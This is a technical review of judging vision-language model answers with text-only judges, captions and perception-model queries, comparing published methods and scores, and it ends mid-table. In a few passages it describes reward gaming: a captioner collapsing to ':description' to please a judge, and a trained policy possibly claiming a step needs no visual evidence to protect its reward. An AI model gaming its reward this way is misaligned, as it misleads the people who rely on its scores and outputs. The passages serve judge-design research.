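GPT-5's score fell most on documents. On embodied scenes it rose from 82.8 to 85.1, but the prompt "Describe this image in detail" scored higher, at 86.8. These scores measure how well a text-only reader answers questions, and a text judge would work from the same sparse descriptions.

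### Comparing generic and question-conditioned captions

Question-specific captions predate today's vision-language models. In *Generating Question Relevant Captions to Aid Visual Question Answering*, Wu, Hu and Mooney (2019) first trained a model to answer questions about photographs from human captions alone, and it scored 59.6%. They then trained a captioner to write a different caption for each question, using the human caption that would most help the model answer each training question. The generated captions raised the accuracy of a model that also received the image from 63.2% to 65.8%, and human captions raised it to 67.1%.

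One of their examples shows that a caption can be relevant to a question without answering it. Asked whether a boy has a full wetsuit on, the captioner wrote that a young man was "wearing wetsuit". A text judge would still have to guess whether the wetsuit was full.

PromptCap (2022) put the question in the captioner's prompt and had GPT-3, which couldn't see images, answer from the caption. Prism (2024), and later CaptionQA, also had one model describe the image and another answer from the description, keeping the second model fixed in order to compare descriptions.

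*BLUEX Revisited* (2025) made this kind of comparison with questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, 610 of which include images. GPT-4o captioned the images twice, once without any context and once with the question and its answer options in view. Eighteen language models then answered from the text. Averaging the published scores gives:

| Readers | No caption | Generic caption | Caption written with question and options |
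|---|---|---|---|
| Nine commercial or large open models | 63.1% | 68.8% | 68.4% |
| Nine models of up to 14 billion parameters | 46.0% | 47.9% | 49.2% |

The conditioned captions were about half as long and worked about as well. Eight of the nine small models did slightly better with them, perhaps because a small model can find the relevant fact more easily in a short text.

This test had little room to show a benefit, though. Across all eighteen models, even the better kind of caption raised the score by only about 4 points over using no caption, because many of the questions hardly needed the image. Exam figures also tend to show one thing clearly. Conditioning the caption on the question would probably help more with a crowded photograph, where a generic caption can describe only some of the dozens of possible relations.

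A model that sees the question can still write a poor caption. In *SafeCap*, a vision-language model is given the image and the question, then writes a caption followed by an answer. Before any training, Qwen3.5-4B averaged 56.4% on six vision tests when it answered directly from the image. A text-only model given its captions averaged 46.6%. On MMVP, which tests fine visual differences, the score fell from 60.7% to 35.3%. Some of the loss may come from the change of model.

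These comparisons all tested question answering, and none had a text judge score another model's answers. The results should carry over fairly well to judging claims that directly answer the question, since the judge needs the same facts as the reader.

### Claims that the question didn't ask for

Suppose answer A gets the cups and the price right and adds that there is a plant beside the till. A captioner given the question but not the answers would probably not mention a plant, because the question doesn't ask about one. A generic caption of several paragraphs might have mentioned it.

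The missing mention is then very weak evidence against the plant, because the captioner would have left it out even if it were in the image. A closed-world judge, which treats unmentioned claims as false, would wrongly penalize such extra details more often than it would with a long generic caption.

With an accepting judge, by contrast, the point values used earlier mean that inventing a detail raises the expected reward when the description covers less than a quarter of the relevant facts. A caption written for the question may cover nearly everything the question asks about and almost nothing else. Training could then teach a policy to answer the question accurately but add invented details about the rest of the image.

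A developer can reduce both problems by also giving the judge a generic caption, which only has to be written once per image. The developer can also state in the prompt that the question-specific caption covers only what is relevant to the question, and instruct the judge not to reward or penalize side claims that neither caption confirms or contradicts.

### Captions that repeat the prompt

Showing the captioner the answers would let it look for the plant, but each claim in them could also influence its description. The vision model in Kumar's film test agreed with all 40 claims it was given, including one about a car that wasn't there. A captioner with the same bias, shown only answer B, might repeat B's claim that four cups stand to the right of the till. The judge would then find that B matches the description perfectly. Showing both answers in random order at least prevents the captioner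 from agreeing with everything.

*Teaching What to Look For* (2026) measured how much a prompt can give away. The project trains a video captioner with the help of questions about what to look for. As a check, a text-only model wrote captions from the questions alone, without the video. The researchers also reworded the questions to reveal more of the content. The scores below are F1, which combines how many of the items in a caption are right with how many of the expected items it includes:

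| Source of the caption | Actions | Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original questions, no video | 20.8 | 14.9 |
| Least revealing rewording, no video | 37.0 | 36.4 |
| Most revealing rewording, no video | 52.7 | 52.9 |
| An agent watching the video | 48.7 | 55.8 |

On the questions that revealed the most about the video, a model that hadn't seen it did about as well as an agent that had. A specific, fluent caption therefore doesn't prove that the captioner looked at the image. The facts leaked in this experiment came from the videos, but candidate answers also contain false claims, and a captioner that copies from them will copy those too.

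Even a plain question such as "What colour is the bicycle?" can wrongly assume that the object is in the picture. In selected examples from *Describe, Don't Ask* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2026), models accept such questions and invent the missing object when the picture contains a scooter. The paper gives no error rate. A captioning prompt can guard against this by telling the model to report when something named in the question isn't visible.

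Ji and colleagues provide a rare result about scoring. Their text judge grades captions against a checklist instead of a description of the image. The model that writes the checklist sees the image, some reference captions, and 4 of the 16 captions to be graded. In one comparison, replacing fixed checklists with ones written this way raised the trained captioner's win rate against its base model from 68.4% to 69.2%. So showing the checklist writer some of the captions to be graded did no visible harm, but the gain is too small to be persuasive.

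### When the caption answers the question

A captioner that has seen the question may answer it instead of describing the image. If the description includes "The answer is four cups", the judge can only compare the policy's answer with another model's guess. Whenever the captioner miscounts, the judge marks a correct answer wrong. Training on such scores would push the policy towards the captioner's mistakes, even where the policy is more accurate.

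Two training methods from 2026 try to prevent this. *See First, Answer Later* (2026) tells the captioner to describe everything relevant to the question but forbids a direct answer. A judge without the image first looks for leaked answers and then tries to solve the question from the description. *Seeing with You* (2026) gives the captioner a reward of

$$R = (1 - \ell)\,\bar{V}$$

Here $\bar{V}$ is the average correctness of a solver's answers when it uses the caption. A language model checks the caption for a leaked answer and sets $\ell$ to 1 if it finds one, which cancels the reward. Both methods train models to answer questions, but a developer could use the same rules when writing captions for a text judge.

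The ban on stating the answer makes sense when the evidence differs from the answer. If someone asks what two flat whites cost, the captioner should report the price of one, £3.80, and leave the judge to work out the total of £7.60. But if the question is how many cups there are, "three" is both the evidence and the answer, so a captioner that strictly obeys the ban must omit the fact the judge needs.

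One way to avoid this is to describe the cups one by one, as in "one beside the till, one in front of it, and one half hidden by a jug". The judge can then count the cups, and the description also records that one was hard to see. The count will still be wrong if the captioner missed a cup.

### Checking whether a description is sufficient

Before relying on a description, a developer can check it with the test from *Bad Seeing or Bad Thinking?*, in which a text-only model tries to answer the question from a vision-language model's notes, and the notes pass if the answer is correct.

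Wang and colleagues used this check as a reward in training. Without it, their model scored 79.7 instead of 86.6 on V\*, a test of small details in large images. It scored slightly higher without the check on two of the three reasoning tests and slightly lower on the third.

On the 979 cases described earlier, the check agreed with the majority of the annotators 86.3% of the time. Calling every set of notes sufficient would have produced 65.4% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement $p_e$ that would arise by chance:

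$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.863 - 0.533}{1 - 0.533} \approx 0.71$$

Kappa is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, so 0.71 is fairly good. But a pass is more reliable than a fail. Annotators found the notes sufficient in 550 of the 594 cases that passed (93%), but insufficient in only 295 of the 385 that failed (77%). A developer could reasonably request another caption after a fail, but a fail doesn't prove that the first caption was poor.

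The annotators saw the correct answer when they judged the notes, so notes that merely state that answer would satisfy both the annotators and the text-only model. In the paper's example, about which company logos are missing from some slides, the notes do state that AWS is the correct answer. The agreement figure therefore doesn't show that the notes contain evidence a judge could weigh independently.

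The check also needs a known correct answer, which a developer usually has during training but not for a user's new question. Without one, the developer can ask the text-only model whether the notes are enough to answer the question, and rely on it to decline when they aren't.

### Training a captioner with a text-only reader

*CapRL* rewards a captioner when a text-only model answers questions correctly from its caption. The captioner sees only the image and a general instruction, so it doesn't write for any particular question. The text-only model has 3 billion parameters and answers multiple-choice questions with the options in random order. To make sure the questions depended on the image, the researchers kept only those that a small vision-language model answered correctly with the image and incorrectly without it.

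They then tested the captions with a fixed text-only reader:

| Captioning model | Average of 11 or more tests | Infographics | ChartQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 39.9 | 40.2 | 65.6 |
| The same model after training | 48.3 | 64.8 | 80.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 48.3 | 60.8 | 80.2 |

The small model matched one 24 times its size. The reader in this test was a fine-tuned version of the reader that supplied the rewards, so the captions may suit that family of readers particularly well.

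Training needed few questions per image. With 20,000 images and one question for each, the average on a smaller group of tests rose from 40.6 to 48.0, and three questions per image raised it only to 48.5. The tests used other images and questions, so the captioner must have learned general habits about what to record. This helps a text judge because one caption can then serve every question about an image.

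The researchers also tried replacing the reader with judges that graded the captions directly. One judge scored short captions higher, and the captioner's output shrank to just ":description". The other scored long captions higher, which encouraged irrelevant padding. A reward based on answering questions avoids both failures, but it does little to discourage false details that the questions don't cover.

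*SafeCap* adapts this approach to safety, where it has no reference answer for the text-only model to match. Its caption reward is

$$R_{\text{cap}} = g \cdot u$$

The factor $g$ is 1 if the policy's own answer and the text-only model's answer agree on whether the situation is safe, and 0 otherwise. The factor $u$ is a judge's grade for how much the caption describes. The judge doesn't see the image, so it can't tell true details from invented ones. The two answers can also agree when both are wrong. For example, if the caption omits a knife and the policy overlooks it too, both answers may be "safe". A separate reward for the policy's final answer could catch some of these cases.

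### Training on descriptions instead of questions

*Describe, Don't Ask* tests whether a model can learn to recognise fine detail by describing images instead of answering questions about them. The model being trained receives a whole image, while a copy of it receives an enlarged crop. Training makes the first model's word choices more like those of the copy, whose input shows the details more clearly. Earlier versions of this method needed a question written for each crop, but Shen and colleagues use the same eleven prompts for all images. One is for a general description, and each of the others is for a single kind of detail, such as visible text or the number of a repeated item.

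The description method raised the 9-billion-parameter model's average on eight tests of fine detail from 61.1 to 71.6, while the best method trained on questions reached 69.5. The description method also scored 69.5 before the researchers added two techniques, which changed how they marked the target region and how many general captions they requested for it. Descriptions alone were therefore about as good as tailored questions, and they took far fewer resources to prepare.

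The mixture of prompts also mattered:

| Prompts used for each region | Average score |
|---|---|
| One kind of detail, eight times | 68.8 |
| Eight different kinds of detail | 69.5 |
| General description, eight times | 70.2 |
| General descriptions and different kinds of detail | 71.6 |

Putting all the topics into one prompt made captions worse in CaptionQA, while separate prompts for separate topics helped in Shen and colleagues' study. The two results aren't directly comparable, because Shen and colleagues tested how well the trained model answered questions about images it could see, rather than giving its captions to a text-only reader. Still, if captioning the image for every question is impractical, a developer could try one general caption plus a few short ones, each about a single topic such as counts, positions or visible text. The number of captions would then stay the same however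 many questions and answers the judge handles.

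## A text judge that questions a perception model

Even a captioner that is given the question writes its description without seeing the answers, so it may leave out details they mention. A text judge, which never receives the image, can instead read the answers first, find the claims that the description neither confirms nor contradicts, and ask a perception model about them.

### The procedure

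The judge starts with a question, one or more answers, a description and a budget of, say, five queries.

1. Split each answer into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own.
2. Compare each claim with the description and label it supported, contradicted or open.
3. Turn each open claim into a question that doesn't reveal what the answer claimed. Merge questions about the same detail.
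4. Send the most important question to the perception model, along with the image.
5. Compare the reply with every claim it bears on, and update the labels.
6. Return to step 4 until no claims are open or the budget is spent. Treat any claim that is still open as unknown.
7. Score the answers from the labels.

The original café caption supports the existence of the cups, the till and the price board. It leaves open three claims in each answer, but these six claims concern only three details, so three queries are enough:

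| Query | Reply | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many cups are on the counter? | three | supported | contradicted |
| As you look at the photograph, on which side of the till are the cups? | left | supported | contradicted |
| What price does the board give for a flat white, if it lists one? | £3.80 | supported | contradicted |

The second query specifies the viewer's left or right, not the barista's. The third allows for a board that doesn't list a flat white, since the caption mentions only a price board. If the judge only has to pick the better answer, any one of these replies would be enough.

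By the earlier formula, a judge that can't query the perception model picks the right answer with probability $c + mp$, where $p$ is its accuracy when it has to guess. If querying raises its accuracy on omitted details from $p$ to $q$, its overall accuracy becomes $c + mq$. With $c = 0.6$, $m = 0.3$ and $q = 0.9$, that is 0.87, up from 0.75 with random guessing ($p = 0.5$).

Most of the remaining loss comes from details that the description misstates. If an OCR transcript misreads the price as £3.30, step 2 labels answer B's price as supported and the judge never queries it. A more careful version would also query any detail the answers disagree on, even when the description seems to settle it.

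### Why the question should leave out the claim

A judge that asks "Are there four cups?" reveals the answer's claim to the perception model, and models tend to agree with what they are told, as the vision model did in Kumar's film study. The judge can avoid this by asking "How many cups are there?", which leaves out the claimed number.

Suppose a perception model says yes to 95% of true claims and 40% of false ones. Asked the open question, it answers "three" 90% of the time, "four" 5% of the time and something else otherwise. (These rates are invented.) The judge checks answer A's claim of three cups and answer B's claim of four:

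| Result | Two yes/no questions | One open question |
|---|---|---|
| Only A's claim passes | 57% | 90% |
| Only B's claim passes | 2% | 5% |
| Both pass | 38% | 0% |
| Neither passes | 3% | 5% |

The main weakness of the yes/no form is that it often passes both claims. The open question can't pass both, and it needs only one call. But it rejects the correct claim slightly more often here because, unlike a yes/no question, it doesn't tell the model what to look for.

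Claims that something exists are harder to turn into open questions. If an answer mentions a plant beside the till, "What kind of plant is beside the till?" assumes that there is one. "What is beside the till?" is neutral, but the model may list a jug and a napkin holder without mentioning a plant, and the judge still can't tell whether there is one. The judge could then ask "Is there a plant beside the till?" and ask the same about an object that is unlikely to be there. If the model says yes to both, its reply is weak evidence that the plant exists.

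*TIM-PRM* (Kuang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) builds open questions into a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution instead of the whole answer. For each step, the model generates a plan for what to check, sends a question to a tool that examines the image, compares the reply with the step, and gives a verdict. If a step describes a graph as a parabola, the question is what shape the graph is. Unlike a text judge, the model also receives the image.

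They tested it on VisualProcessBench, a set of solutions to visual reasoning problems in which people have labelled each step. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect steps, so a model can't do well by approving everything. The 8-billion-parameter version scored 61.7, against 61.1 for Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model with an ordinary judging prompt. The gap was much larger among 2-billion-parameter models, at 60.3 against 51.1. These gains also include the effect of training on examples of verification, so they don't show how much the open questions contributed.

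### Checking facts one by one

Splitting an answer and checking the pieces is an older idea. In *FaithScore*, Jing, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT pick out the parts of an answer that describe the image and break them into atomic facts, such as that there is a car or that a man is ironing clothes. A vision-language model then checked each fact, and the score was the share it accepted. ChatGPT worked without the image, but the vision model gave the verdicts, so this isn't quite a text judge either. FaithScore uses no description of the image, so it has to check every fact, and it does so with leading questions that state the fact and ask for a yes or no.

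On answers from two models, FaithScore's correlation with human ratings was 0.48, while none of the older measures tested exceeded about 0.20. Two further results show where it loses accuracy:

- When people corrected the list of facts, the correlation rose to 0.58. Mistakes in selecting and splitting the text therefore matter, even though only 2% of the facts ChatGPT produced in a sample were its own inventions.
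- The best verifier, LLaVA-1.5, judged 85% of individual facts correctly. With a verifier that was 79% accurate, the correlation was only 0.32.

LLaVA-1.5 was also one of the six open models that Jing and colleagues ranked with FaithScore, and it came first on both main datasets. It may have been the most accurate, but a model that checks its own answers is likely to accept some of its own mistakes.

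Like CHAIR, FaithScore doesn't penalize omissions, so an answer that states a single correct fact and nothing else can get full marks. Its developers suggest reporting the average answer length alongside the score.

### Extracting the facts once

*Grounding the Score* (Wang, Guan et al., 2026) replaces the separate queries with a single list of facts. In its system, EVPV-PRM, the policy writes a solution in steps and states the visual premise behind each step, such as "the radius is 2", or states that the step needs none. An extractor that sees the image and the question lists measurements, relations and structures, each with a confidence value. A program then checks each premise against the list and gives it a support score between 0 and 1.

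The geometric mean of these scores is the answer's reliability, $r$. A separate verifier, which sees the image, gives each step a reward between −1 and 1, and the system multiplies the reward of every visual step by

$$\alpha(r) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(r - 0.5)}}$$

Suppose three premises have support scores of 0.95, 0.9 and 0. The program adds a tiny constant to avoid taking the logarithm of zero, which gives $r \approx 0.01$ and $\alpha \approx 0.007$. A visual step's reward of 0.8 then drops to about 0.006, while a reward of −0.8 rises to about −0.006. Weak support therefore moves rewards toward zero rather than lowering them all, which can soften a deserved penalty.

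The matching rule is closed-world, so a premise that the program can interpret but can't match to a fact gets zero support. Annotators checked the extractor's output on 534 problems and found that it included 92% of the facts needed for a solution. If its omissions are independent, an answer with five true premises has a 64% chance of having all five on the list. In the other cases, one missing fact can reduce the reward for every visual step to zero. The program also accepts numbers within 15%, so a claim of 11 cups would match an extracted count of 10, but a claim of 4 wouldn't match 3.

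EVPV-PRM scored 67.5 on VisualProcessBench. The same paper lists TIM-PRM at 61.7 and VisualPRM, an earlier process reward model, at 62.0. Its ablations include a direct test of judging without the image:

| What the verifier reads | With the image | Without the image |
|---|---|---|
| Structured facts | 67.5 | 54.9 |
| A caption | 63.4 | 52.5 |
| Neither | 62.1 | 48.2 |

The facts helped more than a caption in both columns, but even with them, performance still fell 12.5 points when the image was removed. Wang and colleagues trained the verifier with images, so a verifier trained on text alone might lose less.

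In another ablation, deleting facts from the list lowered the score to 35.8, far below the 62.1 scored with no list. This is consistent with the system treating an incomplete list as complete.

The multiplier $\alpha$ itself probably explains little of the 67.5. The test counts a step as correct when its reward is above zero, and multiplying by a positive number can't change the sign. The gain more likely comes from the verifier reading the extracted facts. (The paper does report small changes in the score when the 0.5 threshold moves, which doesn't fit this description of the test.)

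The multiplier can matter when the system ranks whole answers, because the ranking depends on the size of each reward. Wang and colleagues had three policies write eight solutions per problem and used EVPV-PRM to choose one:

| Policy size (parameters) | Single answer | Chosen by VisualPRM | Chosen by EVPV-PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32.8% | 41.4% | 41.7% |
| 26 billion | 37.2% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
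| 38 billion | 45.4% | 50.7% | 55.2% |

Most of the improvement comes from using any reward model to choose the answer. EVPV-PRM's advantage over VisualPRM is negligible for the smallest policy and 4.5 points for the largest.

### Rewards built from checked claims

None of these systems has yet been used to train a policy, but *ClaimDiff-RL* trains one using a judge that sees the image. The judge, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, lists the differences between the policy's caption and a reference caption, then checks both sides of each difference against the image. It can find either caption, both or neither correct on each point, so the policy isn't penalised for adding a correct detail. One version of the reward compares the policy's errors with the reference's, and another counts only the policy's. If the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a neutral reward, because full marks would favour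 captions that avoid specific claims.

The policy was a 32-billion-parameter model first trained on Gemini's captions. Training used 10,000 images, with eight captions for each. On Capability, a test of detailed captioning, the comparative reward raised the average from 69.5 to 71.5, with larger gains on object counts (44.1 to 49.8) and spatial relations (57.9 to 64.2). The version that counted only the policy's errors averaged 69.3. Rewards based on a single overall score lowered the average to 67.9 with a reference and 65.8 without one.

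A separate 160-image benchmark from the same project has an explicit rule for claims in a caption that the human reference lacks. The judge checks each one against the image and labels it verified, false or ambiguous, and only false claims count as hallucinations. Three experts checked about 300 of the judge's labels, including some for missing facts, and agreed with 87% of them.

Tan, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Multimodal Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Verifier for AI Agents*, present Argos, a verifier that uses a model to choose among six scoring functions. Argos receives the image, the question, the correct answer and the policy's response. The scoring functions include exact matching, numerical matching with a 5% tolerance, a comparison of meaning, and a test of object locations. For the location test, the policy gives coordinates for the objects it mentions, and detection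 and segmentation models check whether each point falls on the named object.

A wrong final answer gets no credit for good intermediate work. When the answer is right, the reward is

$$R = \frac{1 + G + 0.1\,Q}{2.1}$$

where $G$ is the share of points in the right place and $Q$ is a score for the quality of the reasoning. With $G = 0.5$ and $Q = 0.8$, the reward is 0.75.

Training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 61.4% to 85.3% on CounterCurate, a hallucination test mostly about left and right or up and down. The extra checks don't seem to explain this gain, since in a smaller ablation, a model rewarded only for correct answers scored 82.5% on this test and one trained with all the checks scored 81.9%. The checks did help a little elsewhere, raising BLINK from 55.8% to 57.6% and HallusionBench, another hallucination test, from 48.0% to 49.1%.

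Tan and colleagues compared Argos with a reward based only on final answers, a comparison that doesn't isolate the benefit of choosing checks for each example. The choice is also narrow, since the prompt specifies one location check in almost every case, followed by one way of comparing the answer with the correct one. Another weakness is that the location check tells the detector which object to find, much like a yes/no question, and the detector in PROVE often accepted false claims.

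### How much of this evidence concerns text judges

| System | Does the model that gives the verdict see the image? | Published use |
|---|---|---|
| FaithScore | yes, though the model that splits the answer doesn't | evaluation |
| TIM-PRM | yes | evaluation of steps |
| EVPV-PRM | yes, except in ablations | evaluation of steps, choosing among answers |
| ClaimDiff-RL | yes | reward training, evaluation |
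| Argos | yes, though some checks compare only text | reward training, filtering training data |

None of the five is a text-only reward model that writes its own questions and supplies the reward for training. Three provide evidence only from evaluation or from choosing among finished answers. The two that trained a policy used judges with access to the image, and Argos also had the correct answer. The case for training with a text judge that asks questions is therefore inferred from separate findings: answers can be split into claims, checked claims can make a useful reward, and extracted facts help a judge without the image. The EVPV-PRM ablation suggests that such a judge would still do worse than one with the image, though it tested a fixed list of facts rather than follow-up questions.

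### What the questions can't fix

If the judge doesn't extract a claim, the claim is never checked. In FaithScore, ChatGPT misclassified about 9% of text fragments when deciding which ones described the image. In EVPV-PRM, the policies failed to declare a visual premise for 5.9% of the steps that needed one, ranging from 10.6% for the smallest policy to 1.2% for the largest. Those policies were not being trained on the reward. A policy that was could protect a positive reward by declaring that a doubtful step needs no visual evidence.

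An answer can also omit a fact it should have included. Questions built from the answer's claims won't reveal the omission, so the judge should also write questions from the user's request. A reference can help too. On the same captions, the judge in the ClaimDiff-RL benchmark found 0.80 missing facts and 1.52 hallucinations per caption when it had a reference caption, but only 0.44 and 0.97 when it didn't.

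The perception model may also be unable to detect the detail. If a jug hides most of the third cup, the model may answer "two" however the judge words the question. Repeating the question then produces the same answer but no new evidence. An enlarged crop or a different model has a better chance of exposing the mistake.

Errors that the perception model shares with the policy are worse, because the policy is rewarded for them. Suppose the policy miscounts the cups in 10 of 100 photographs. A perception model with unrelated weaknesses might repeat the same wrong number in one of those ten, while one closely related to the policy might repeat it in six, and training would reinforce those six mistakes. ClaimDiff-RL is vulnerable to this problem because Gemini wrote both the captions the policy first learned from and the references, and also judged the results. If Gemini misreads a sign, the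 policy's caption and the reference may contain the same error, and the judge will find no difference to check.

A definite reply can also make the judge too confident, because a count of "three" looks the same whether the cups were in plain view or half hidden. The EVPV-PRM extractor attaches a confidence value to every fact, yet annotators found that 18% of its facts, and 26% of the relations, were wrong. A judge should at least let the perception model answer "can't tell", and should treat the claim as unresolved when it does.

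### Cost and accumulated error for ten claims

Suppose an answer makes ten claims and the description settles four of them. Assume that the image takes 1,000 tokens, each question with its reply takes 100, and the text judge uses 2,000 in total to split the answer and reach its verdicts. An image judge that scores the answer in one call uses 1,500. (All these figures are illustrative, and they leave out the original description.)

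| Method | Calls that process the image | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Query all ten claims separately | 10 | 13,000 |
| Query the six open claims separately | 6 | 8,600 |
| Put the six questions in one call | 1 | 3,600 |
| Image judge | 1 | 1,500 |

Separate queries make the text judge use almost six times as many tokens as the image judge. Combining the queries reduces this to 2.4 times, but one question may then influence the reply to another. Text tokens may be cheaper than image tokens, and separate queries can run at the same time, so the difference in price or waiting time could be smaller than the difference in tokens. At the scale of ClaimDiff-RL's training set, with eight answers for each of 10,000 images, six queries per answer would mean 480,000 calls to the perception model.

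Extracting facts once saves few calls. For eight solutions of ten steps each, TIM-PRM needs 80 verifier calls and, because it uses its tool in about 21% of steps, about 17 tool calls, for a total of about 97. EVPV-PRM needs 80 verifier calls and one extraction, for a total of 81.

Errors also add up. If each query gives the right verdict with probability $a$, and the errors are independent, the chance that $n$ verdicts are all right is $a^n$:

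| Accuracy per query | Six queries all right | Ten queries all right |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 38% | 20% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% |

FaithScore's best verifier was 85% accurate. At that rate, ten queries produce an average of 1.5 wrong verdicts, and a rule that rejects an answer after one failed claim would reject four out of five answers whose ten claims are all correct. A score based on the share of accepted claims is less affected by each wrong verdict, but can still hide a small difference between two answers.

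Suppose two answers share nine true claims and differ only on the tenth, which one answer gets right and the other gets wrong. If the judge checks each answer separately, with 85% accuracy on each claim, its errors on the nine shared claims often obscure the difference on the tenth. The better answer gets the higher score only 56% of the time. The two tie 23% of the time, and the worse answer scores higher the rest of the time.

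If the judge instead asks one open question about each detail and applies the reply to both answers, any mistake on the nine shared claims affects both scores equally. The better answer then wins whenever the reply about the tenth detail is right, which is 85% of the time. Reusing replies also halves the number of queries, so a judge comparing several answers to one question should store each reply and use it for all of them.

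## Comparison with a judge that sees the image

Follow-up questions recover some of what a description leaves out, but a developer can also give the judge the image itself. The judge is then not limited to the facts in a caption. If an answer mentions a plant beside the till, the judge can look for the plant without calling another model. In principle, a judge that sees the image can't do worse than a text judge, because it could write its own description and judge from that alone.

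The disputed MMHal-Bench scores show what can go wrong when a judge doesn't have the image, but a judge that has the image may not use it. The vision model that approved all 40 claims about *Big Buck Bunny* received the right frame each time.

### A preference for the more informative answer

*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much image judges rely on the image by removing it. Six models chose the better of two answers, with and without the image, and were scored on how often they agreed with people. On pairs from the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, GPT-4o scored 66.5% with the image and 65.5% without it. Removing the image lowered a model's score by at most 2.9 points, and two models did slightly better without it. On VL-RewardBench, a harder set, scores were 1.9 to 4.0 points higher with the image.

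To find out what the judges were relying on instead, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o read each pair without the image and pick the more informative answer. It considered helpfulness, relevance, depth and detail, but not accuracy. On a sample from each benchmark, its choices matched people's in 91% and 94% of cases. The researchers then split the pairs by whether the answer people preferred was the more informative one, and defined informativeness bias as the difference in a judge's accuracy:

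$$\text{IB} = \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer more informative}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{preferred answer less informative}}$$

These are the results on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs, with the image:

| Judge | All pairs | Preferred answer more informative | Preferred answer less informative | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 66.5% | 85.3% | 26.3% | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.9% | 79.9% | 39.3% | 40.6 |
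| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 65.3% | 82.2% | 29.3% | 52.9 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 65.4% | 80.4% | 33.3% | 47.1 |
| Phi-4-multimodal | 59.2% | 68.6% | 39.1% | 29.5 |

People preferred the less informative answer in only 32% of the pairs, and every judge scored below 50% on those pairs. A program that always chose the more informative answer would score 68% without using the image, higher than any judge in the table. This helps explain why removing the image lowered accuracy so little. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, GPT-4o's accuracy would be about 56%.

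Part of the effect comes from length, since informative answers tend to be longer. When Zou and colleagues padded the shorter answers with repetition, GPT-4o's bias fell from 59.0 to 44.6 points. Some of the remaining bias may be reasonable. If people prefer the more informative answer two times out of three, a judge that can't make out the deciding detail should lean towards that answer, so even a sensible judge that sees images poorly would have a positive score on this measure.

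Failure to perceive the image doesn't explain every case. In one example, the question was about the name of a park, and one answer falsely claimed that the name was carved on a bench. The judge chose that answer, although the same model, when asked the question directly, replied that the image didn't show the name. The paper gives several such examples but doesn't report how often this happens.

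Text judges probably have this bias too. When judges were not given the image, the bias grew by up to 18.6 points. Those judges had no caption either, and a good caption would presumably reduce some of that increase.

### Correcting the answers before comparing them

Zou and colleagues propose a correction called BIRCH, which needs no training:

1. The judge checks both answers against the image, fixes what is wrong and removes what the image doesn't support, with an explanation.
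2. It merges the corrected answers into one text, the anchor.
3. It compares the original answers with the anchor and picks the better one.

For the café photograph, the anchor would include the three cups to the left of the till and the £3.80 price of a flat white. If answer A also included a plant, the anchor would either keep it or contain a correction that there isn't one.

BIRCH raised accuracy by 2.6 to 9.8 points across eight models and two benchmarks. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8% on the MLLM-as-a-Judge pairs. On the pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, it rose from 26.3% to 45.3%, which is still worse than guessing. The method needs one extra call and roughly doubled the judging time for the model the researchers timed.

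Two simpler methods did little to improve accuracy. In one, the judge first answered the question and used its answer as a reference. This lowered GPT-4o's accuracy to 65.1%, partly because the judge began to reject true details that its own answer had left out. In the other, the judge received the image plus a caption it had written. Accuracy changed by −1.8 to +1.5 points, and in the park example the judge still accepted the invented name because the caption didn't include whether a name was visible. Text can therefore lead a judge to reject true details and miss errors even when it could have checked the image.

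BIRCH's anchor is itself a description, written with the image, the question and both answers in view. A text judge could do BIRCH's third step, though Zou and colleagues don't report trying this. The anchor may also repeat errors from the answers. In one failure, it repeated the figure of 5.2 million from a wrong answer, when the correct figure was 5,200 million.

### Writing down observations first

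In *MJ1*, Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) also have an image judge put what it sees into words. They argue that a model attends less to the image as its output gets longer, so a score at the end of a long analysis may depend mostly on text. Their judge therefore describes the images first, then lists the claims in each answer, marks each claim as consistent or inconsistent with its description, evaluates both answers, and scores them.

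On Multimodal RewardBench 2, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and other leading models of late 2025 scored 70–76%, and the best open models scored about 64%. Three of the benchmark's four tasks involve generated or edited images, so these figures are only weak evidence of how well the models judge answers to questions about photographs.

With the new prompt and no training, an open model improved from 62.4% to 66.2% on image editing and from 53.4% to 55.1% on reasoning. Each test had 500 examples, so the smaller gain could easily be chance. After training, the model averaged 77.0% over all four tasks. To check for position bias during training, the researchers swapped the two answers, along with the judge's notes about them, and rewarded the judge if its preference swapped too. Before they added this check, the model picked the first answer about twice as often as the second.

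Kumar and colleagues also gave the untrained judge the wrong images or a blank grey square. In both cases its accuracy fell close to chance, whereas the judges in Zou and colleagues' study did almost as well without the image. The tasks probably account for most of the difference. A judge choosing the better of two edits has to compare the images, and the text gives few clues. Notes on the wrong image also mislead the judge, since they accurately describe a different scene.

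Rewarding consistency doesn't guarantee that the judge uses the image. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that a model could write observations that fit together and survive the swap without basing them on the image.

### The same judge with different inputs

The cleanest comparison would give one judge the same pairs of answers about photographs three times, once with the image, once with a caption, and once with both. No published test appears to do this, but several come close.

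Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025), in *AgentRewardBench*, tested judges on recordings of AI agents carrying out tasks on websites. Experts had marked each attempt as a success or a failure. GPT-4o mini read the agent's actions and reasoning, and received the final web page as a screenshot, as a structured text version of the page, as both, or not at all:

| Final page | Precision | Recall | F1 |
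|---|---|---|---|
| Not included | 60.7 | 73.9 | 66.7 |
| Text | 61.5 | 86.1 | 71.7 |
| Screenshot | 64.5 | 78.3 | 70.8 |
| Both | 62.1 | 81.7 | 70.6 |

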